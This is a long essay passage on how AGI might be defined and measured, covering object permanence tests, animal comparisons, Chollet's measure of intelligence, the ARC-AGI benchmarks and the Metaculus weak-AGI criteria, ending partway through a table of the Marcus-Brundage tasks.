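### Object permanence as a sign of a wider model

Many people who mention object permanence value it only as a sign that a system has a model of the world, meaning an internal picture of what exists and how it behaves that is separate from what the system currently perceives. *Situation Perception* (2026) defends the tests on these grounds, arguing that they show whether an agent can build up a picture of a physical situation that lasts through time and gaps in observation, and not merely whether it can follow an object. Zhang and colleagues add that failures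 of this kind probably lead to others. For example, a video generator that lets solid things pass through each other can't produce a realistic collision either.

Object permanence is a sensible indicator of cognitive development in babies. The Bayley Scales, a standard assessment of infants, include object permanence tasks as an early marker of that development, according to Simply Psychology's *object permanence*. But this use relies on what psychologists know about how babies develop. Using the same indicator for machines requires evidence that the ability goes with a wider model of the world in them too.

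Comparing many systems could help show whether object permanence tests measure something broad. If scores on the tests predicted how well the systems packed a suitcase, tidied a room or followed a story, and did so better than the systems' size alone, that would suggest they do.

Evidence of transfer would be stronger still, but so far it is mixed. On IntPhys, V-JEPA became about equally sensitive to object permanence, continuous movement and constant shape without being trained specifically on any of them, which fits the idea of a shared model. On InfLevel-lab, however, it did well on object permanence but no better than untrained networks on gravity and solidity, and on IntPhys 2 it lost most of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million animations about hidden and solid objects. Raters ranked it first of 14 when a moving screen hid a group of still objects but eighth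 when objects collided, although its training covered both. These results suggest a set of partly separate skills more than a single model of the world.

Researchers can also look inside a system. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the ball's position from RecurrentVLM's internal states, and the position was still readable after 100 swaps. They also copied part of the stored state from one game into another and counted how often the model's answer changed to match. A similar experiment could test the defenders' claim. Researchers could change a hidden cup's location in a robot's stored state, then check whether this changed where the robot searched, what it told its owner and which shelf it avoided bumping. If it changed all three, those abilities would be drawing on the same record of the world. If it changed only the robot's answer to the shell game, the robot would have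 learned that game but not a more general ability.

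## Comparing AI systems with cats, apes and other animals

Some people compare AI with a whole animal instead of testing for a single ability such as object permanence. The best-known comparison comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, who has long said that AI systems are less intelligent than a house cat.

### LeCun's house cat

In 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players, LeCun said that "in terms of general intelligence we're not even close to a rat", according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. In a post of 5 February 2023, which Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces, he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before the human level. He also wrote that a house cat had "way more common sense and understanding of the world" than any large language model.

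A year later he added an argument about size. He put a cat's brain at about 800 million neurons, with 2,000 connections (synapses) for each:

800 million × 2,000 = 1.6 trillion synapses

LeCun equated a synapse with a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network. According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 had 1.76 trillion parameters, split across eight models of 220 billion each. LeCun argued that if a system as big as a cat's brain is still less clever than a cat, it must lack something other than size. A cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some degree.

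The linguist Mark Liberman objected on Language Log that a synapse is far more complicated than a parameter, so the model may be much smaller than the cat's brain. His readers pointed out that most of a cat's neurons deal with seeing, hearing and moving, which would leave the model with more capacity for reasoning. These corrections have opposite effects and nobody knows how big either should be, so comparing parameters with synapses proves little. LeCun's argument doesn't depend on that comparison, because he can point to things that cats do and AI systems don't.

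In May 2024, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI wrote that it was urgent to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that we would first need "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* recounts.

LeCun has since left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion from investors. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes its goal as AI that understands the physical world the way a child or an animal does. In April 2026 LeCun told an audience that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In September he said in Paris that language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront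 pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

What he thinks is missing is a world model, which he defined at Brown as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action:

next state = f(current state, action)

A cat that wants to reach a shelf could use such a model to compare jumping from the floor with jumping from a chair, and pick the action with the better predicted outcome. LeCun complains that almost none of the AI systems that now take actions can make such predictions.

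This is easier to defend than LeCun's 2024 list. Language models have become much better at planning and reasoning about problems posed in text, so a general claim that cats plan better would now need qualification. The evidence about the models' understanding of physical events is more favourable to LeCun, though he also has a company to promote.

### A ranking, a research target and a rebuke

LeCun compares AI systems with cats for different purposes, and each needs different evidence. Saying that a cat is smarter than an AI system ranks the two, which assumes a scale that applies to both. To use the cat as a research target, engineers only need to believe that it has useful abilities their systems lack, whichever is smarter overall.

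In his reply to the OpenAI researcher, LeCun rebuked hype by suggesting that people who worried about superhuman AI were getting far ahead of themselves. His argument works only if dangerous AI would need the abilities of a cat. A system could conceivably break into computer networks without being able to find its way around a kitchen, so AI might be dangerous even if LeCun is right about cats.

None of these remarks defines AGI, and LeCun rejects the term. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence is not general. On this view, people are good at the range of tasks that mattered for their ancestors' survival and don't notice what they can't do. Many animals have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation. The argument is hard to reconcile with a ranking that puts cats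 one step below humans, but it is compatible with using the cat as a research target.

Some definitions of AGI mention animals. In his letter *AGI Progress Report*, deeplearning.ai founder Andrew Ng quotes a Wikipedia definition that requires the ability to learn "any intellectual task that human beings or other animals can". Taken literally, the reference to animals makes the definition harder to meet, because "any" covers every species. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, buries seeds in thousands of places each autumn and finds many of them months later. If that counts as an intellectual task, no human being would qualify as generally intelligent, and if it doesn't, the definition needs a rule for which animal tasks do.

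Ng called the definition reasonable but doubted that comparing AI with humans and animals was the most useful approach. He wrote that AI was a long way from matching them but had already surpassed them in some valuable ways.

### Whether animals have a level

The phrase "cat-level AI" makes sense only if a cat's abilities are at roughly one level. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested a similar assumption about apes by giving the same set of tasks, the Primate Cognition Test Battery, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and cause and effect, such as finding a reward after someone had moved its container. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating and working out what another individual was trying to do.

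| Average success | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

A researcher who gave only the physical tasks would have put chimpanzees level with two-year-old children, but one who gave only the social tasks would have put them far below. An average across all the tasks would fall in between and match neither result. The physical score also averages over differences between tasks. For example, the chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to get a reward.

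Frans de Waal and other primatologists questioned whether the social comparison was fair. The children dealt with an adult of their own species and had a parent nearby, while the apes dealt with a member of another species through a barrier. The apes did well on the physical tasks under the same conditions, so they were not just too nervous or uninterested to take part. But the objection is harder to dismiss for the social tasks, because they depended on understanding a human partner.

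House cats also perform unevenly on tests of physical understanding. In 2009 Britta Osthaus and colleagues tested whether 15 cats could pull strings to get food that they could see but not reach. The cats succeeded with a single string. With two parallel strings, only one of which had food on the end, none of them reliably chose the right one. An AI system could therefore match a cat on the two-string test by guessing, and still be far worse than a cat at crossing a crowded room.

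#### Memory for numerals

Comparisons between species also depend on how much practice each has had. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Kyoto who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared briefly on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He got about 80% right even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds. University students did about as well as Ayumu with longer exposures, but got only about 40% right at 210 milliseconds. Newspapers reported that a chimpanzee had a better memory than people.

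Ayumu, though, had practised for years, unlike the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task in 2009 and found that they matched his accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result with two students in 2010. Even these tiny samples are enough to refute the claim that humans can't match him, but they don't show that people and chimpanzees find the task equally easy to learn. Unequal practice also distorts comparisons between AI systems and people, such as those on the pattern puzzles in IQ tests.

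### A general factor within species

Ranking animals would be easier to justify if each had a general ability that affected its results on every task. Researchers have looked for one by giving many members of a species several tests, as psychologists do with people. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found that those that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly. A general factor accounted for 38% of the variance. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues also found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees and estimated that genetic differences explained about half of its variation.

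Other studies found less evidence of general intelligence. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues analysed the results of the primate battery and did not find a single general factor in either chimpanzees or children. Spatial tasks formed a separate group in both species. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations from studies of many species and found an average correlation of only 0.185, which they considered weak support for general intelligence in animals.

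The percentages can make a weak factor look strong. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the first principal component accounts for this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With four tests and a correlation of 0.185, the share is 39%. It would be 25% if the tests were uncorrelated, and about 58% with a correlation of 0.44, which is typical of human IQ tests. By this formula, the 38% that Matzel and colleagues found with five tasks corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.23.

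Even a strong factor might not reflect intelligence, because a calm or hungry mouse may do better in every maze than a frightened or well-fed one. A factor that describes how mice differ from one another also can't show how far a mouse is from a cat, let alone from a language model.

### Methods from comparative psychology

Psychologists can't ask animals how they solved a problem, so they have developed methods to avoid being misled by the animals' behaviour. These methods may be more useful to AI researchers than any ranking of species.

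#### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, gave him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. Hans often answered correctly even when a stranger asked the question, so von Osten didn't appear to be cheating.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner. Without realising it, people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof and straightened up a little when he reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw them straighten up.

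*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) describes a "Clever Hans effect of AI", in which a neural network gets the right answers by a shortcut that has little to do with the problem. If the test questions resemble the training data closely enough, the shortcut works on both and can't be detected from the score. As with pattern puzzles, the remedy is to test the ability on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Pfungst's method of changing one condition at a time also works on machines. The paired questions about the car wash use much the same method, since a small change removes the need to bring the car.

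#### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one can explain its behaviour. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn to open a garden gate. Tony pushed his head through the railings in many places until he happened to lift the latch, and over several weeks he gradually stopped trying the other places. A visitor who had not seen him learn might have thought that he understood how latches work.

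Applying the canon to a language model would mean ruling out memorised answers before crediting it with reasoning. The canon is harder to apply to machines in general because it assumes that abilities can be ranked from lower to higher. Memorising a library, for example, would be an astonishing feat for an animal but is comparatively easy for a language model.

The canon can also lead researchers to underestimate a system, since the simplest sufficient explanation isn't always the true one. Morgan later clarified that researchers can explain an animal's behavior by a higher ability if they have independent evidence that the animal has it.

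#### Competence and performance

Competence is what an individual is capable of, while performance is what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction for language, where a tired speaker may make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. The distinction matters at least as much for animals. Gibbons once seemed less intelligent than other apes because they failed to pull in food with strings that lay flat on the ground. In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height, and the gibbons succeeded. Their long, hooked hands are suited to swinging from branches but have difficulty picking things up from a flat surface.

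The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people often forget this distinction when they compare humans with machines. He recommended giving the machine the same limits as people, giving people the same limits as the machine, or giving each the same problem in a form that suits it.

His work with Zhenglong Zhou illustrates the second approach. Image classifiers confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, a mistake people normally wouldn't make. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can just call the pattern static. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the labels too, the participants picked the classifier's answer far more often than chance. Some of the apparent difference between how classifiers and people see therefore came from the instructions.

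Failing to catch a mouse isn't much evidence about a language model's intelligence, because the model has no body. The same is true of a cat that can't summarise a newspaper, because cats have no language. It would be fairer to give the model a body, even a simulated one, and test it on problems that animals can solve.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

Researchers have attempted such a comparison in the Animal-AI environment, the simulated arena described in the discussion of object permanence. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a design based on experiments with animals. In a good experiment, the task requires only the ability being tested and things the animal can already do, and the researchers have removed other cues. For example, a rat in a maze with eight arms shows spatial memory by avoiding the arms where it has already eaten, but only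 if it can't smell which ones still contain food.

The simulated animal is a ball that can move forwards and backwards and turn. It sees the arena as a grid of pixels and gains points by touching green or yellow spheres, which represent food. Unlike a real rat, a program may start out unable to get around an obstacle, so the researchers gave developers an arena where their programs could practise with all the objects, but kept the 300 tests secret.

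The Animal-AI tests fall into ten categories, and the easiest only require the program to reach food in an open space. Others involve choosing between rewards, getting around walls, avoiding dangerous areas, remembering a layout when the lights go out, finding hidden food, comparing quantities and using objects as tools. Over 60 entrants competed in the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, mostly with programs that had learned by trial and error.

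Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tests into an online game and compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the programs. Children of every age did better on most of the tests, even against the two best programs. The programs were about as good as the children at basic navigation but worse at making detours, finding hidden objects and working out where food must be by ruling out other places. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which introduces a similar environment for an agent with limbs, calls the competition's results disappointing but says the best programs also did as well as a child on numerosity and internal modelling.

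Both the children and the programs did badly on the tests of tool use. Without the children's scores for comparison, the programs' low scores might have looked like a weakness peculiar to machines. Voudouris and colleagues borrow the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of exaggerating what people can do. In one well-known experiment, a crow bent a wire into a hook to reach food. That sounds easy for a human, but children don't reliably think of it until they are eight to ten.

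Despite its name, the competition didn't compare programs directly with animals. Voudouris and colleagues hoped that animals might one day play the game with a joystick or touchscreen, but in 2022 they could only make indirect comparisons with laboratory experiments. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) present a newer version with buttons, food dispensers and over 12,000 tests of object permanence alone. They report that some experiments in the arena are still too hard for the best systems, and the direct comparisons they describe are still with human players. Since no cat has a score on these tests, a program's score can't be converted into a cat level.

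#### Language models in the arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, the study in which children outperformed language models, used the same 40 tests with three leading models of 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands, such as turning 90 degrees or going forward ten steps. They could write down their thoughts before acting. Each model attempted each test three times.

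The models passed some of the easiest tests and very few of the harder ones. No model beat the top ten programs from the Olympics in any category. Showing the models a worked example didn't help much.

The researchers cautioned that much of this might be a failure of performance. The children could steer continuously, while a model had to specify a whole movement in advance and saw only one picture once it was finished. A model that turned right round could therefore miss food that had been beside it. Models often lined up almost correctly with the food but rolled past it. They were also limited to 30 sets of commands per test and, unlike the children, couldn't learn from one test to the next.

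These limits make it hard to tell poor physical understanding from poor steering, and companies have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. The results show what language models could do in 2024, so they can't support a claim that current systems perform worse than a child or an animal in the arena.

### The embodied Turing test

In 2023, Anthony Zador and 26 other researchers, including LeCun, gave the fullest defence of animals as a research target. They proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal must behave as competently as the real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through the trees. Alan Turing's original test was a conversation, so a system could pass it without being able to do anything else.

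Zador and colleagues argue that current AI mostly lacks animals' ability to act purposefully in their surroundings, adapt quickly when conditions change and run on very little energy. Like Moravec, they stress that these abilities evolved long before language, and they say that language depends on them. They add that researchers could progress gradually by starting with a simple animal, such as a worm or a fly, and moving on to mice and primates.

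The defence is strong when applied to systems trained on text. People have written so much about the world that a model can often give a sensible answer about a physical situation by drawing on their descriptions. A cat judging a jump has no description of the gap, so its success must come from its own perception and movement, and perhaps from something like a world model. Animals therefore separate physical competence from verbal knowledge more cleanly than human test-takers do.

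The proposal is weaker as an account of the route to AGI, because it ranks animals from simple to complex and relies on progress with one helping with the next. In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised psychologists for ranking animals this way and traced the habit to the ancient idea of a great chain of being. The cat and human lineages separated around 90 million years ago and have both been evolving ever since, with cats becoming better at hunting by night and humans at language, so cats are not an earlier stage of human beings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about a single scale of intelligence apply here too.

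There is some evidence for ranking species by general intelligence. In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species using reports of behaviours such as innovation, tool use and learning from others. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others, even after allowing for how much researchers had studied each species, and a single factor explained about 65% of the variance. This suggests that some primates are more broadly capable than others. But primates are closely related and have similar senses and hands. The more two animals differ in ancestry and body, the less comparable their results on the same task are, and a language model has no body and no ancestors in common with any animal.

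Builders can avoid this difficulty by using the tasks as goals without ranking machines against animals. A robot that could cross an unfamiliar house in the dark, remember where it had seen food and land safely on a narrow shelf would be a clear advance in robotics, whether or not anyone said it had reached the level of a cat. That alone would not justify calling it AGI, since a machine could do all of this without being able to learn anything that a cat can't.

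## Defining AGI by a benchmark or a list of tasks

Comparing a machine with a cat is difficult partly because the two haven't taken the same test. A benchmark avoids that difficulty by giving every system the same tasks and scoring rule, so people who want a definition of AGI often turn to one. The rules are public, so a sceptic can check what counted as a correct answer. The result is an exact number, which people can use without having to settle whether the system really understood. If AGI means scoring 85% on a certain test, it arrives on the day a system first reaches that score.

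Once developers know which test matters, they can train a model on millions of similar problems, as they can with IQ puzzles. A pass is then weaker evidence of wider ability, even if the training data contained none of the actual test questions. AI companies have strong reasons to train for the test, since a record score brings publicity and customers.

### How skill can be bought

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a theory of intelligence around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He began with chess, where many researchers in the 1970s thought a machine would need planning, learning and most of the other abilities people use in the game to beat the best players. Deep Blue did so in 1997 without them, and what its makers had learned was of little use beyond similar board games.

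Chollet argues that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence only in people. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. Engineers can instead "buy" the same skill for a machine, in Chollet's term, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying so much training data that it includes something close to every situation the machine will face.

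A lookup table is the simplest example. Suppose someone records a good move for each of a billion situations in a video game, and in each new situation, a program copies the move from the closest recorded one. With enough recordings the program will play superbly, but it will be no better at any other game. Chollet thought OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, was closer to such a table than to a person. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

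Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its practice and how far it has to generalise. His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For one task and one course of training, it comes to roughly this:

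intelligence = value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much importance the tester gives the task, and skill is the level that counts as solving it. Difficulty is how far the system has to go beyond what its training covered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it got from practice. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6, and both have priors of 0.2. If one needed 0.1 units of experience and the other needed 1, their scores are 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1) = 0.5. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent at this task, although an ordinary benchmark would give both the same score.

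Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce a given result, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that length. In practice, his definition is mainly a guide to what a fair test must control for.

Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently shows intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An elderly judge, for instance, may be slow to learn a new card game and still reason about a hard case better than any quick student. Chollet would attribute that to skill the judge acquired earlier. This is consistent, but it means that his concept of intelligence differs somewhat from the ordinary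 one.

### A puzzle in coloured squares

Chollet published his own benchmark with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, and the answer is correct only if the grid's size and the colour of every square are right.

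One such puzzle might begin with a pair in which a red bar near the left edge slides right until it touches a blue square. In the second pair, a red L-shape moves up from below until it touches the blue square. In the third, a red cross starts on the right and moves left. The new grid has a red shape at the top and a blue square at the bottom. Most people will see, without being told the rule, that the red shape should drop until it meets the square. A solver who had seen only the first pair could just as well conclude that red things move four cells to the right.

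The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real objects. Chollet wanted them to require only knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. This includes knowing that objects persist, so Chollet expects every test-taker to start with an ability that some people propose as a test of AGI.

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them private, so that developers couldn't solve them by hand and program in the answers. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle. But Chollet had no evidence yet that success on the puzzles correlated with success at anything else. He called his hopes for what a successful solver could do "highly speculative", and warned that they might prove wrong if the puzzles could be solved by unintelligent shortcuts.

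### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of ready-made grid operations. Language models did badly until December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the tests, says the benchmark pinpointed when AI systems began to reason at length before answering. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated and asks whether models that draw the right grid have learned a rule they can apply to closely related problems.

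A much smaller system gives another reason to doubt what a high score means. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the technology company Cognizant reports that a model with only 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public puzzles. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one chip. o3 had drawn wide attention for a similar score, though on a different set of puzzles. The designers had built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model and created extra training examples by altering existing ones. In 2019, Chollet had described both methods as ways to raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalize.

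ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but more complex puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest got 24% on the private set. The contest limited how much computing an entry could use. Commercial models outside it did better, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026.

Chollet and his co-authors also found signs of a subtler kind of contamination. They give models the grids as digits, without mentioning ARC or colours, but a Gemini model used ARC's colour code in its reasoning. Its training data presumably included many ARC puzzles, which could help it solve the private ones even if it had never seen them.

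Systems with equal scores can also differ greatly in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on all three versions of the benchmark, found more than thousandfold differences in cost efficiency between systems with similar accuracy.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so extended trial and error lowers the score. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

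### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, which come from the same set of games. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each new frame of the game, passes the model's chosen action back, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can see.

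The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods for managing a long session. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why session management mattered. The official harness at the time deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model was like a chess player who loses his memory after each move and has only a list of moves and a few notes to go on.

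OpenAI's alternative kept the reasoning and replaced long histories with summaries, a technique called compaction. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra gained even more from similar treatment:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
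| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and admits that TNW had made it too. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

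ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Chollet argues similarly in The Decoder's report that if ordinary people can solve a new task without instructions or tools, AGI shouldn't need special help either. But the people who tried the games could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people, though the Standard harness is fairer for comparing it with its competitors.

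A typical person would not score 100%, although ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, and Astra's scores come from a different set of games. If the estimate is roughly right, though, Astra did better than the average tester even with the Standard harness.

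### Why saturation doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It designs each benchmark to find a gap between people and machines, so a perfect score shows only that that gap has closed. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra saturated it. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems people face outside a test.

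Astra's result did contradict one of ARC Prize's predictions. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. It had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished a level as its human baseline. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

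This is impressive evidence of efficient learning within a game, but Chollet's formula also takes into account what a system knew beforehand. In his 2019 guidelines, he advised against giving such a test to systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Outsiders can't tell how much the model had already practiced puzzle games, just as they can't tell how much practice it had with the IQ puzzles.

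*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate objection that a definition tied to one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only a talent for such puzzles. This objection applies more to using an ARC score in place of Chollet's definition than to the definition itself, which covers any range of tasks the tester chooses.

Companies have less reason to advertise a benchmark once it is saturated. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and promoted it with tests of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The benchmark charts that blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* do not include ARC-AGI-3.

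### The Metaculus question

Combining several unrelated tests makes it harder to pass by preparing for one kind of problem. The forecasting website Metaculus did this for its question about when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. Its users predict a date, so the site needed conditions for deciding when the event had happened. It chose four tests that a typical college-educated person should be able to pass. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met three of them, as Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported:

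| Test | Required result | Mollick's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas | At least 90% correct | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics | As good as the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
| The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | None |

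Some of these passes are open to question. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas and below 80% on a harder set, although later models have done better. In the best-known experiment with GPT-4.5, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, but they had only five minutes to question it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone tries to expose the machine.

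The three passes also came from three different models, while Metaculus requires a single system. Under the question's terms, which Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes, the system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing a game. A bundle of four specialised programs would not qualify.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard to learn by trial and error because the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Metaculus limits practice to 100 hours, far less than earlier programs needed to explore the game thoroughly. This limit makes the test the closest one to Chollet's idea of intelligence.

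Metaculus users' forecast for weakly general AI has moved later even as models have improved. They once expected it on 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. By July 2026, their forecast was August 2028.

This is less strange than it sounds, because the date depends on whichever condition is met last:

date of weakly general AI = the latest of the four dates on which one system meets each condition

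If one model can already do three of the four tasks, the Atari game is the only task where progress can bring the date closer, and companies that sell chatbots have little commercial reason to work on it. Someone also has to run all four tests on the same system and announce the result.

A forecast can also move later simply because time passes. Suppose that at the start of 2024 forecasters think success is equally likely in 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2027, which puts the median at the end of 2025. If two years pass without success and the forecasters learn nothing else, 2026 and 2027 are still equally likely. The median moves back a year, to the end of 2026, although nothing has made them more pessimistic about AI.

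Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks about learning the game in under 30 minutes, which sounds harder than the 100-hour version. Its forecasters at one point expected success by April 2026. The later date for weakly general AI may therefore have more to do with the requirement for a single system, or with doubts about whether anyone will run the tests, than with the game itself.

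### The coffee test

Wozniak's coffee test sets a single task instead of a list, which is to make coffee in a stranger's home. The machine has to find the kitchen, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how the coffee maker operates. Most adults could do it, and the unfamiliar house makes it hard to script the machine's movements in advance.

As a definition of AGI, though, the coffee test has the same fault that Chollet found in chess. A company could train a robot in 10,000 kitchens with every common type of coffee maker, until a new kitchen differed little from those it had already seen. The robot might then pass reliably and still be unable to make toast. The test also excludes any system without a body, whatever else it can do. A tester could reduce the first problem by choosing the household task only after the robot arrived, but that would replace the coffee test with a different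 test.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a longer list in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
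| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
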